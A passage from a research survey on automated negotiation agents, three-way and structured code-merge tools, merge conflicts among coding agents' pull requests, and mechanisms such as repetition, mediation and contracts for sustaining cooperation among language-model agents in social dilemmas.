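| Mamenchis | 0.636 | 0.863 | 1.498 | 99.3% |

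Mamenchis finished far behind the winner, but it almost always reached a deal and had the highest combined payoff. A company whose own agents negotiate with each other cares about the combined payoff, so using Mamenchis on both sides would serve it better than these rankings suggest.

Renting and colleagues acknowledge that the portfolio agent has no way to detect when an opponent has learned to exploit it. The agent must also be trained on opponents and problems that resemble the ones it will meet, and every agent has to support the same protocol.

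### Learning to negotiate problems of any size

Tuning still requires someone to design the adjustable agent. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from its payoffs, needs less design work. But an ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, and a scenario with eight issues needs more of both than one with three. Earlier researchers either trained on one fixed scenario or reduced every scenario to the same few summary numbers, which loses information.

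Renting, Moerland and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by representing a scenario as a graph, or a set of linked nodes:

- Each option has a node with its score, how often each side has offered it, and whether it was in either side's last offer.
- Each issue has a node with its weight and its number of options. It is linked to the nodes for those options.
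- A head node, linked to every issue, holds the number of issues and the time that has passed.

A *graph neural network* updates each node using information from its neighbours, with the same learned formula for every node. After four updates, another formula converts each option node into a score for including that option in the next offer. The head node determines whether the agent accepts an offer. The formulas don't depend on the number of nodes, so a trained network can negotiate scenarios of different sizes.

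The researchers first tested the network on a single fixed scenario, against a 2023 learner by Higa and colleagues that can only handle the scenario it trained on. The two achieved similar payoffs, so the network's ability to handle other scenarios did not obviously lower its payoff. The network also did well on randomly generated scenarios that it had not trained on, each with 200 to 1,000 possible deals. Its opponents in those scenarios were three simple agents that lower their demands on a fixed schedule and one that makes random offers.

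When the researchers added agents from the 2022 competition to both the training and the tests, the network's payoffs fell sharply against every opponent, including the four simple ones. They think this happened mainly because the nodes hold only the last offers and some counts, which is too little to recognise different kinds of opponent. Competition agents also tend to hold out until the deadline. To learn to beat them, the network would have to make a long series of pointless offers before waiting improved its payoff.

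The network therefore generalized across scenarios but much less across opponents. Even its good results came against opponents it had trained with, so they are not evidence that it can negotiate with new ones.

### Purpose-built negotiators in a crowded market

ANAC agents negotiate in isolated pairs, but a real buyer can often go to another seller. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra et al., November 2026) simulates a freight market to study this. Every shipper haggles over price with every carrier at the same time, and each side gets six turns. A matching procedure then pairs them so that no shipper and carrier would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. A carrier can therefore agree on a high price and still lose the job to a cheaper rival.

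Nine purpose-built programs competed on both sides of the market:

- Two (R and RV) follow hand-written rules for making concessions.
- One (IS) searches for a good offer by guessing the other side's limit many times.
- Two (OPT and OPT2) calculate the offer with the highest expected value.
- Two (ML and ML2) learned to imitate OPT2's offers.
- Two (RL and RL2) learned by trial and error, RL in isolated negotiations and RL2 against rivals.

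The researchers ran 400 rounds with all nine programs on each side. To test scarcity, they also ran 432 rounds with two carriers removed and 432 with two shippers removed, covering every possible pair of removals. The table gives the average profit per round, in dollars, for five of the programs when they acted as carriers.

| Carrier | Equal numbers | Carriers scarce | Shippers scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
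| ML2 (imitation) | 98.5 | 111.9 | 65.1 |
| RL (trial and error, alone) | 90.4 | 142.0 | 40.8 |
| OPT2 (optimisation) | 83.5 | 113.8 | 64.4 |
| OPT (optimisation) | 79.8 | 78.7 | 75.4 |
| R (simple rules) | −45.8 | −18.5 | −62.1 |

No program was best in every condition and role. With equal numbers of carriers and shippers, the top four carriers were too close to separate statistically. RL beat all eight rivals when carriers were scarce, but when shippers were scarce it found a customer in only 16% of rounds, compared with 62% in the balanced market. Its training had not taught it that a rival could take a customer who had already agreed a price with it.

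RL2 had trained against rivals and, as a carrier, found a customer in more than 91% of rounds under every condition. But it negotiated poor prices. As a shipper, it opened with offers of about 94% of its maximum, which carriers accepted at once. The researchers traced this to a fault in its training. The input describing its other negotiations always had the same value, so RL2 never learned to use it.

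How well a method performed depended on the agent's role. R came last among the carriers in all three conditions but second among the shippers in the balanced market. When carriers were scarce, the differences between shippers were not statistically significant, so someone designing a shipper for that market might as well use the simplest program.

A simple strategy can also win in ANAC's own scenarios. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues cite Dave de Jonge's 2022 study of MiCRO, a strategy that neither learns nor models its opponent. MiCRO outperformed the strongest agents from four years of the competition by exploiting regularities in the scenarios. The tuned agent and the portfolio won tournaments that used scenarios of this type, but MiCRO came too late to enter them. Their margins may therefore reflect the weakness of the other entrants more than the value of tuning.

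### Language models as general negotiators

A language model can negotiate about anything its user can describe, without a new program for each scenario. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues tested nine openly available models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, in a smaller version of the freight market. Each model received its price limits and the history of offers, and competed with R, OPT2 and ML2 for the same customers.

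The models did significantly worse than OPT2 and ML2 in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none. Against R they lost 10 of 18 comparisons and won 4, with 4 undecided. Two of those wins came from models that usually failed to reach a deal. A round without a deal counts as zero, and R lost money on average as a carrier, so a model could beat R in that role by making no deals.

The best model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, earned an average of $1,264 a round as a shipper. This was more than any of the three purpose-built programs earned, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached a deal in only 2.5% of rounds because it kept exceeding the 90-second time limit on the researchers' workstation.

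These results are a poor guide to what current language models can do, because the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025 and the researchers tried only one prompt. The researchers also work for a company that develops automated freight negotiation, so they have a stake in the comparison.

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested newer models with a benchmark called TERMS-Bench. Each of 13 models negotiated a price in the same 1,800 episodes against a simulated counterpart. The main measure was the share of the surplus that the model captured. If a seller will accept $60 or more and a buyer will pay up to $100, the surplus is $40, and a seller that gets $90 captures 75% of it.

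The models competed with three simple rules that concede 1%, 10% or 30% of the remaining distance to their limit with each offer. Under the 30% rule, a seller with a limit of $60 that starts at $100 would next ask for $88, and then $79.60.

| Negotiator | Surplus captured | Possible deals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 99.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.6% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.6% | 99.2% |
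| 30% rule | 38.7% | 99.9% |
| 10% rule | 29.0% | 94.5% |
| 1% rule | 27.3% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 52.2% |

Twelve of the models comfortably beat all three rules. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, lost to all three. But these rules are much weaker opponents than OPT2 or ML2, and neither study tested the newer models against strong purpose-built programs.

TERMS-Bench compares the models with the best possible strategy against its simulated counterpart. The researchers wrote that counterpart, so they could compute the strategy with dynamic programming. The strategy is an extreme kind of specialised negotiator, built with full knowledge of how its counterpart behaves. GLM-5.1 came closest, reaching 76.8% of the optimum.

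The models made poor use of information that could have helped them. All 13 captured less surplus when the simulated counterpart's messages contained real clues to its attitude. Friendly messages led models to concede too much. In another test, giving Claude Opus 4.7 the exact probabilities of the counterpart's hidden characteristics closed only 1% of its gap to the optimum.

### Training a model to bargain

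*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) first compared five models from 2025 in 15,000 negotiations over second-hand and retail goods. OpenAI's o3 captured the largest share of the surplus as both buyer (47.2%) and seller (77.0%), and closed the highest share of deals in each role. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum price, compared with about twice for the other models, then conceded quickly enough to close the sale. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest, captured the smallest share of the surplus (24.3%) and closed the smallest share of deals (86.4%).

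A strong negotiator can also push a weak one into a deal it should refuse. In some of the scenarios, the seller's minimum was higher than the buyer's maximum, so the right outcome was no deal. GPT-4.1 still sold below its minimum 11.5% of the time when o3 was the buyer, while o3 never did so when selling to a copy of itself.

The researchers then trained two small Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, in two stages. The models first learned to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then brought the number of deals back up but lost some of the extra surplus. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal. Imitation also made the models' share of the surplus vary less between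 cheap and expensive items, and this carried over to opponents they had not trained with.

### Language models and the guarantees of protocols

Zlotkin and Rosenschein wanted protocols under which agents have no reason to depart from the recommended strategy. A second-price auction has this property. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If an agent values an item at $50, bidding less cannot lower the price it pays when it wins, and it might lose an item it could have bought for $45. Bidding more could make it pay over $50. Its best strategy is therefore to bid $50, whatever the others do.

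Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran an auction of this type 30 times with each of two language models. One model bid its true value every time, while the other did so in only 3.3% of trials, although its bids were usually close. Both models had the same auction rules, so the proof that honesty is the best strategy did not ensure that a model would bid honestly. In every trial, the item still went to the agent that valued it most, but small bidding errors could change the winner when two agents value an item almost equally.

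## Merging code changes: text-based, language-specific and generic tools

Conflict is evident when agents bargain over a price, but programmers who edit the same file often discover a conflict only when a merge tool combines their separate copies. Coding agents also work this way, so their conflicts go through the same tools.

Some merge tools treat every file as plain text, and others work on a single programming language. A newer group applies one general method to many languages, using a short description of each language. Researchers have compared all three kinds on thousands of real merges.

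### How a three-way merge works

In a *three-way merge*, a tool compares two edited copies of a file with each other and with their common ancestor, the last version they shared. The tool needs the ancestor because, when one copy has a line that the other lacks, either the first programmer added it or the second deleted it. If only one programmer changed a part of the file, the tool keeps that change. If both changed the same part in different ways, it reports a conflict, marks the place and leaves the decision to a person.

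Whether a merge tool reports a conflict depends on the units it compares. Git, the version-control system most programmers use, compares lines. Duarte, Borba and Cavalcanti (2025), in *LASTMERGE*, show the drawback with a Java method (a named block of code) that takes money out of an account. One programmer makes the method `public`, so that any part of the program can use it. The other makes it `static`, so that it belongs to accounts in general rather than to one particular account. Both edits change the same line, so a line-based tool reports a conflict. Java allows both words, in either order, so a tool that parses the code can keep both and write `public static void debit(int amount)`.

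Text merging can also miss a real conflict. *MergirafSemi* (Lopes, Accioly and colleagues, 2026) describes two programmers who add methods with the same name and parameters in different places in a file. No lines overlap, so a text tool accepts both. In Python, the later method may silently replace the earlier one.

### The semistructured compromise

*Semistructured Merge* (Apel, Liebig and colleagues, 2011) describes a trade-off between generality (the range of files a tool can handle) and expressiveness (the range of conflicts it can resolve). Text merging works on any text file but ignores its structure. Structured merging uses the structure, but someone has to build and maintain a tool for each language. A single web application may contain five languages, and nobody can predict every type of file a project will need.

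Apel and colleagues' tool, FSTMerge, uses a compromise called *semistructured merging*. It parses a file only down to whole methods and leaves the contents of each method as text. Suppose two programmers add different methods, `top` and `size`, at the same point in a file. A text-based tool reports a conflict because it can't determine which should come first. FSTMerge keeps both because it treats the order of methods as irrelevant. If the programmers edit the same method, FSTMerge merges its contents line by line, because the order of instructions usually matters.

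FSTMerge gets these facts from an annotated grammar, a formal description of the language's syntax with notes on which elements can change places. Developers can also add *conflict handlers*, short routines for one kind of element in one language. For instance, if one programmer adds `Serializable` to the list of interfaces a Java class supports and another adds `Flushable`, a handler can combine the two lists. Annotating a grammar or writing a handler takes a few hours. For a language with no grammar, FSTMerge falls back on text merging, much as Klein's system for design disputes fell back on broader advice.

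Apel and colleagues tested FSTMerge on 180 merges from 24 projects in Java, C# and Python. In 60% of the merges, it reported an average of 34% fewer conflicts than text merging, but in another 26% it reported an average of 109% more. Renaming caused the increases, because a tool that identifies methods by name treats a renamed method as one deletion and one addition, so it reports a conflict if the other programmer has edited the original.

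The handlers mattered less than Apel and colleagues expected. They defined handlers for 54 kinds of element, mostly to count how often each would apply, and in most projects the handlers seldom applied. Most of the improvement came from one general fact, that the order of certain elements doesn't matter.

Knowing that declarations can usually change places helps a merge tool less in some languages than in others. A Java class consists mainly of declarations, but a JavaScript file can mix functions, which can also change places, with instructions such as `total = total * 2`, which can't. *Semistructured Merge Tools*, a research group's summary of its own work, reports that existing semistructured algorithms did not work directly on JavaScript. The group adapted them and built two tools, which reported fewer false conflicts than text merging. The gains were much smaller than for Java, where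 the group's tool S3M had halved the number of reported conflicts.

### False conflicts and missed conflicts

A merge tool may report few conflicts only because it merges incompatible changes. *The Impact of Structure on Software Merging* (Cavalcanti, Borba and colleagues, 2019) compared semistructured merging with fully structured merging, which also parses the contents of methods.

In one of their examples, a line of code stores a value under a key. Programmer A moves the key into a variable, and programmer B changes how the program builds the value. Structured merging combines these compatible changes, while semistructured merging reports a false conflict because both programmers changed the same line.

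Now suppose A also changes the key. A expects the old value under the new key, and B expects the new value under the old key. Structured merging still combines the edits without a warning, and the program stores the new value under the new key, which neither programmer wanted. The semistructured tool reports a conflict, this time correctly.

Cavalcanti and colleagues replayed more than 43,000 merges from 508 Java projects using semistructured and structured merging. The two approaches disagreed in about 24% of the merges where at least one reported a conflict. Semistructured merging reported false conflicts in 36 merges and missed real ones in 5, while structured merging reported false conflicts in 4 and missed real ones in 39. Semistructured merging may be the better choice despite its extra false conflicts, because a false conflict wastes a programmer's time but a missed one can put a bug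 into the finished program.

### What a generic tool needs to know

LastMerge and Mergiraf are structured tools that work on many languages. Both get their parsers from Tree-sitter, a framework for which programmers have already written grammars for more than 350 languages. Each language then needs a short case description covering two main points:

- **Where order doesn't matter.** Mergiraf's *Commutative merging* suggests starting with import statements, which load other code, and with the declarations inside a class.
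- **How to identify an element.** A method's identity might be its name and the types of its parameters. Mergiraf's *Conflicts solved* gives the example of a data file in which both sides add an entry named `new_letter`, with different values. The order of the entries doesn't matter, but their names must be unique, so Mergiraf reports a conflict instead of keeping both.

Developers can also add code for a particular language. LastMerge's Java version, for example, has a routine that groups import statements so that the tool can match them after someone reorders them. But according to Mergiraf's developer guide, a parser and a list of file extensions are enough for basic support for a language.

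### The LastMerge experiment

Duarte and colleagues tested whether generic tools are less accurate than tools built for one language. They compared each generic tool with a Java tool whose algorithms it adapts: LastMerge with jDime, and Mergiraf with Spork. This made it easier to separate the effect of generality from the effect of using a different algorithm.

They ran all four tools on 5,229 merges from open-source Java projects where both sides had changed at least one file in common. When one tool in a pair reported a conflict and the other produced a clean merge, they checked the clean version. If it matched what the project's developers had committed, or passed the project's tests, they counted a false conflict against the first tool. If it failed the tests, they counted a missed conflict against the other. They did not count errors that both tools made.

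LastMerge and jDime disagreed about whether there was a conflict in 7.5% of merges, and Mergiraf and Spork in 11.3%.

| | jDime (Java only) | LastMerge (generic) | Spork (Java only) | Mergiraf (generic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False conflicts | 153 | 130 | 150 | 290 |
| Missed conflicts | 29 | 85 | 107 | 62 |

LastMerge reported 15% fewer false conflicts than jDime but missed nearly three times as many real ones. Mergiraf missed 42% fewer real conflicts than Spork but reported almost twice as many false ones. Duarte and colleagues emphasise the two reductions, but if both kinds of error count equally, the generic tool did worse in each pair. LastMerge made 215 errors to jDime's 182, and Mergiraf made 352 to Spork's 257.

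Generality doesn't seem to be the main cause. Duarte and colleagues examined 40 of the disagreements by hand and traced most of them to settings and details of implementation:

- jDime did not use names to identify fields, the data items that belong to a class. When one programmer added a field named `code` and another added `age`, it treated them as rival versions of the same field.
- LastMerge identified methods by name and parameters. When one programmer added a parameter to a method and another edited its contents, it treated the original method as deleted and reported a false conflict.
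- Mergiraf tries text merging first and parses the code only if that fails, while Spork always parses. In four of five cases, Spork reported false conflicts where Mergiraf's text merge had succeeded.
- Spork silently deletes an element that one programmer removed and the other edited. Mergiraf always reports a conflict, which catches real problems but also adds false alarms.

Developers could make any of these choices in either kind of tool. The Java-specific tools had worse settings than their generic counterparts in some cases and better ones in others, so restricting a tool to one language did not ensure that it described that language correctly.

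The generic tools were also at least ten times faster on average, but mainly because they are written in Rust, which runs faster than Java, the language of jDime and Spork. Duarte and colleagues conclude that generic tools can replace language-specific ones. The evidence supports this for Java, though 40 cases is a small sample and the researchers built one of the tools. They could not repeat the comparison in other languages because few have their own structured merge tool, which is also the best practical argument for generic ones.

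### A wider test in five languages

Lopes and colleagues built MergirafSemi, a semistructured version of Mergiraf that also needs a list of the elements to leave as text. They tested it on 21,615 merges in Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, counting errors in much the same way as the LastMerge experiment. The table gives their total results across all five languages. "Text merging" is the standard line-based method, diff3.

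| Comparison | Tool | False conflicts | Missed conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With structured merging | MergirafSemi | 646 | 130 |
| | Mergiraf | 28 | 403 |
| With text merging | MergirafSemi | 69 | 862 |
| | Text merging | 234 | 70 |

The more structure a tool used, the fewer false conflicts it reported and the more real ones it missed. Text merging uses so little information that it reports a conflict whenever two people have edited neighbouring lines, though sometimes they do need to discuss those edits. MergirafSemi's 862 missed conflicts are less alarming than they look, since the researchers counted only merges that failed to compile or failed a test. A team that runs good tests after every merge would find them quickly, but a team with poor tests might not.

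The results also fit the earlier finding about JavaScript. In Java, text merging reported 33 false conflicts that MergirafSemi avoided, and MergirafSemi reported only 3 that text merging avoided. In JavaScript the figures were 89 and 45, so MergirafSemi's relative advantage was much smaller.

Lopes and colleagues also compared MergirafSemi with S3M, the semistructured tool built for Java. S3M crashed or ran out of time on 627 of the 1,479 Java merges (42%). On the rest, S3M was safer, missing 13 conflicts that MergirafSemi caught, while MergirafSemi missed 27 that S3M caught. S3M also reported more false conflicts, 11 to 6.

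### Conflicts between coding agents

Products such as Codex and Claude Code now let one agent divide a job among several subagents that work in parallel. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) found that this raised test pass rates by only about 1 to 5 percentage points on randomly chosen tasks, at up to 3.8 times the cost. Agents working for different people also submit changes to the same project, usually as *pull requests*, sets of changes that the project's maintainers can accept or reject.

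In *AGENTICFLICT*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) used Git to merge 107,026 pull requests from five coding agents into their target projects. They found text conflicts in 27.67%. The rate was about 15% for GitHub Copilot and 32% for OpenAI Codex. It also rose with the size of the change, from about 10% for requests that typically changed two lines to nearly 30% for those that changed around 25.

Ogenrwot and Businge included only pull requests that maintainers had not accepted, so these figures don't describe agents' pull requests in general. Conflicts are probably more common among unaccepted requests. The study also didn't compare agents with humans. Apel and colleagues cite research from well before coding agents existed that found conflicts in 23% to 46% of merges in four large projects, so the agents' rate isn't obviously unusual.

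Because a conflict with the main version of a project may not involve another agent, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, looked at pairs of agent pull requests that were open at the same time. They merged one pair from each of several hundred projects. Conflicts occurred in 119 of 601 pairs (19.8%) from the same type of agent and in 48 of 115 pairs (41.7%) from different types.

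Agents from different companies may appear to work badly together only because the projects that use several types of agent are more prone to conflict. In a follow-up, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026) compared same-type and different-type pairs of agents within the same 60 projects. Conflict rates were 28.3% for same-type pairs and 43.3% for different-type pairs, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.078). The researchers no longer claim that mixing agents causes more conflicts.

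A better merge tool would remove only some of these conflicts. Xu and colleagues found that in 27% of the conflicts Git reported, one agent had deleted a file that the other had edited. A tool cannot determine by parsing the code whether the project still needs the file.

A coordinator also can't rely on checking whether two agents changed the same files. Subramanian and colleagues found that in 47% of the conflicting pairs, the two requests had not changed any of the same files. The agents had started from different versions of the project, and the merge brought in older changes as well as their own. A trial merge usually took about 0.02 seconds, so the researchers recommend trying every pair when merging is that fast, instead of predicting which pairs will conflict.

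### Changes that merge cleanly and fail together

Two changes can also merge without a text conflict and still produce a broken program, which programmers call a *semantic conflict*. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a program that reads prices from a database. Agent A adds a cache, a temporary store of recently used prices, and changes the existing update function to clear outdated entries. Agent B, working from the original code, adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database. Each change works alone, but if someone uses B's function after the merge to cut a cached price from 100 to 80, the program still returns 100 because the cache has kept the old price.

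Neither text merging nor parsing is designed to catch this error. The rule that every price update must clear the cache exists only in this program, so a description of the programming language can't contain it. A test can catch the error, but only if someone has written one for that situation.

Xia and colleagues' benchmark, STALE, counts a test failure as a semantic conflict only if the test passes with each change alone and fails with both. The researchers first used 417 pairs of past changes to Django, a Python web framework. Agents redid both changes in each pair separately, and only 1 of 834 runs produced a semantic conflict. An earlier count had been much higher, partly because the researchers had run more tests on the merged code than on each change alone, so some failures that seemed new were bugs already present in one of the changes.

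They then built 36 tasks around 12 real Django functions. A script renamed a function, added a required input or changed the type of its result, while an agent wrote code that relied on the old version. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs, even though the text merged cleanly. When the agent received a short, accurate message about the other change, 82% of the runs succeeded.

Neither failure rate shows how common semantic conflicts are in practice. The researchers designed the constructed tasks to cause these conflicts, and the Django pairs came from changes that people had already reviewed and made compatible. Measuring the real rate would require records of agents' work from before anyone reviewed or repaired it.

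### Merging afterwards or taking turns

If agents' changes often conflict, designers can improve the tool that merges them or stop the agents from working in parallel without knowing about each other's work. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches with pairs of requests from imaginary developers who don't know about each other.

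In the "contradictory" pairs, the obvious solutions clash but a joint solution exists. For example, one request might call for using a function's next free input to select data fields, while the other calls for using the same input to turn on compact output. Giving each feature its own input satisfies both. In "complementary" pairs, the two pieces of code have to work together, so the agents must make compatible choices about things like the format of the data they exchange. The table gives the share of pairs in which Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests.

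| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent receives both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents take turns | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents work in parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents work in parallel and know of each other | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents work in parallel and can send messages | 20% | 63% |

When agents worked in parallel on contradictory requests, the merge method made little difference. Simply applying both sets of edits succeeded in 10% of cases, Git's merge in 14%, and a language model trained to resolve conflicts in 16%. The model helped more in tests with openly available agents, where it raised the average from 9% with Git to 19%. Agents that took turns in those tests succeeded in 60% of cases. With Claude Opus 4.8, taking turns used about as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as working in parallel.

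Taking turns works because the second agent can read the first agent's code before writing its own, but it doesn't always preserve that code. When the requests contradicted each other, the second agent overwrote the first agent's work in 23% of handovers. Across both kinds of task, showing agents the history of earlier edits raised overwriting from 15% of handovers to 30%. Agents that could see who had made an edit often treated it as a failed attempt at their own task, whereas agents without the history sometimes built on the same code as if it had always been there.

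Turn-taking is also hard to extend beyond a few agents. In a project with 100 agents, the last would have to wait for the other 99 to finish.

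## Social dilemmas: four ways to sustain cooperation, tested across four games

Coding agents mostly break each other's work by accident, so it helps to show one agent what the other has done. In a social dilemma, even an agent that can see everything has a reason to choose the action that leaves everybody worse off. Game theorists have proposed several general mechanisms, which are rules added to a game to give selfish agents a reason to cooperate.

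*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested four families of mechanism on the same agents in the same games. Earlier studies had usually tried one mechanism in one or two games, because a hand-written or specially trained agent works only under the rules it was built for. A language model can read a description of any rules and play, which makes a comparison possible. Every mechanism can in theory sustain cooperation in all the games, but in the tests one closed 80% of the gap between universal defection and universal cooperation, while another closed less than a quarter.

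### The four games

The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same structure as Baumann's version, with smaller payoffs.

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating costs an agent 1 point and gives the other agent 2, so two selfish agents again both defect.

In the Public Goods Game, three agents each have 1 point and can keep it or put it into a shared pot. The pot grows by half, and all three agents get an equal share, including any that kept their point. If everyone contributes, each gets 1.5 points. But a contributed point returns only half a point to the agent that gave it, so each agent does better by keeping its point.

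In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5. If they choose the same price, each earns that amount. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus $2, and the more expensive one earns the lower price minus $2. If both charge $5, each earns $5, but a seller that drops to $4 earns $6 and leaves its rival with $2. The rival would then do better at $3, and the undercutting continues until both charge $2.

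In the Trust Game, the agents have different roles. An investor has already put $1 into a partner's business and decides whether to add another $4. The business quadruples the money, and the partner decides, without knowing the investor's choice, whether to split the proceeds equally. If the investor adds the $4 and the partner shares, each gets $10. If the partner keeps everything instead, it gets $20 and the investor gets nothing. The partner always earns more by keeping the money, so a sensible investor holds back the $4 and both end up with $4.

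### How the mechanisms work

Under *repetition*, the same agents play repeatedly, with a record of past moves. After each round, another follows with probability *δ*, so the agents never know which round is the last. An agent playing the *grim trigger* strategy cooperates until someone defects, then defects from then on. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating with this agent earns 2 points in every round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − *δ*). Defecting from the start earns 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperating is at least as good if *δ* is 0.5 or more. The experiments used a *δ* of 0.8, which makes cooperation worth 10 points and defection 7.

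Under *Reputation*, each agent meets a new partner every round and sees that partner's record. Defecting still brings an immediate gain, but future partners may defect in response. However, an agent that defects to punish a cheat then has a defection on its record, just as the cheat does. Tewolde and colleagues therefore tried two versions. Reputation− shows only the partner's own past rounds. Reputation+ also shows the histories of the agents that the partner met, and of the agents that those had met. This allows a fairer rule, under which an agent loses its good standing only if it defects against a partner in good standing.

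*Mediation* lets an agent hand over its move to a mediator that has announced in advance what it will do.

1. Each agent designs a mediator.
2. The agents vote, approving as many designs as they like. The design with the most approvals wins, and a random draw settles ties.
3. Each agent either delegates to the winning mediator or chooses its own move.

A good mediator for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if both agents delegate and defects if only one does. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, because it earns 2 rather than 1 if the other agent delegates, and the same as defecting if the other agent doesn't. A mediator that also cooperated for a lone delegator would fail, because the other agent could earn 3 by defecting.

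*Contracts* attach payments to actions. Agents propose and vote on contracts in the same way as mediators, but the winner takes effect only if every agent signs it. Suppose a contract makes any agent that defects pay the other 2 points. The Prisoner's Dilemma then has these payoffs:

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **First agent defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

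Cooperating now earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other agent does. If both cooperate, nobody pays anything.

### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues brought known results together in one theorem. Let *uᵢ*(*x*) be agent *i*'s payoff from outcome *x*. Take any game with a Nash equilibrium *s*\* and another outcome *a* such that

*uᵢ*(*a*) > *uᵢ*(*s*\*) for every agent *i*.

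The agents can then obtain the payoffs of *a* in a *subgame-perfect equilibrium* under mediation or contracts, and also under repetition or Reputation+ if the continuation probability *δ* is high enough. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no agent could gain by changing its strategy at any point in the game, even a point that play would not normally reach. This excludes empty threats, which an agent would not want to carry out if another agent defied them.

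The proof uses the same idea as grim trigger. The agents plan to play *a*, and if anyone deviates, they fall back on *s*\*. The threat is credible because *s*\* is already an equilibrium, so no agent gains by refusing to take part in the punishment. Under mediation, if any agent does not delegate, the mediator plays *s*\* for those who did. Under contracts, the agents fall back on *s*\* if they fail to adopt a suitable contract. Once signed, such a contract makes *a* the best choice for everyone through sufficiently large payments.

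The proof for repetition and Reputation+ assumes that agents see the whole history, but in the experiments they saw only the last three rounds. For short histories and for Reputation−, Tewolde and colleagues proved a weaker result that guarantees a Nash equilibrium but allows empty threats. Three rounds are enough for these games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector loses an expected 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points over three rounds of punishment, more than the 1 point it gained by defecting.

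The theorem also shows only that cooperation is possible. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under each of these mechanisms. An agent gains nothing by cooperating if the others always defect, and if one agent rejects every contract, the other's signature has no effect.

A different contract protocol removes the bad equilibria. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) had one designated agent propose a contract, which could include a payment for signing. They proved that, with a wide enough choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximizes the agents' total payoff. But the proposer takes all the gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the other agent would get 1 point without a contract, so the proposer has no reason to leave it with more and ends up with 3 of the 4 points available from mutual cooperation. Christoffersen and colleagues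 note that this hardly matters for a fleet of robots coordinating their locations, but is clearly unfair in some other settings.

### Equal in theory, unequal in practice

The tests used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. Stronger models have since appeared. Every combination of models played each game three times under each mechanism except reputation, which needed a changing group of partners. Each model was instructed to maximise its own points, and neutral labels replaced the names of the games and moves in the prompts.

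With no mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they used step-by-step reasoning. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated often. The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
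| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation− | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation+ | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

A proof that several methods are equally general is therefore a poor guide to which one to build. The theorem covers what agents could do if they all settled on the right strategies, but the mechanisms differ in how hard those strategies are to find. Under repetition, every agent has to work out that cooperation will benefit it and trust the others to do the same. Under contracts, one agent with a good proposal can do most of the reasoning for the group. In most games, the agents unanimously approved at least one proposed mediator or contract 70–90% of the time.

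Mediation did worse than contracts partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the best move but still picked a move at random to stay unpredictable.

No mechanism was best in every game. Repetition did best in the Trust Game but poorly in the Public Goods Game, where each agent has to deal with two others at once. Using contracts in every game gave an average of 0.80, and choosing the best mechanism for each game would raise that only to 0.83.

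Contracts benefited some agents more than others. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have got from universal cooperation, because other agents paid it. Claude averaged 0.56. In the Public Goods Game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected, although its score varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts.

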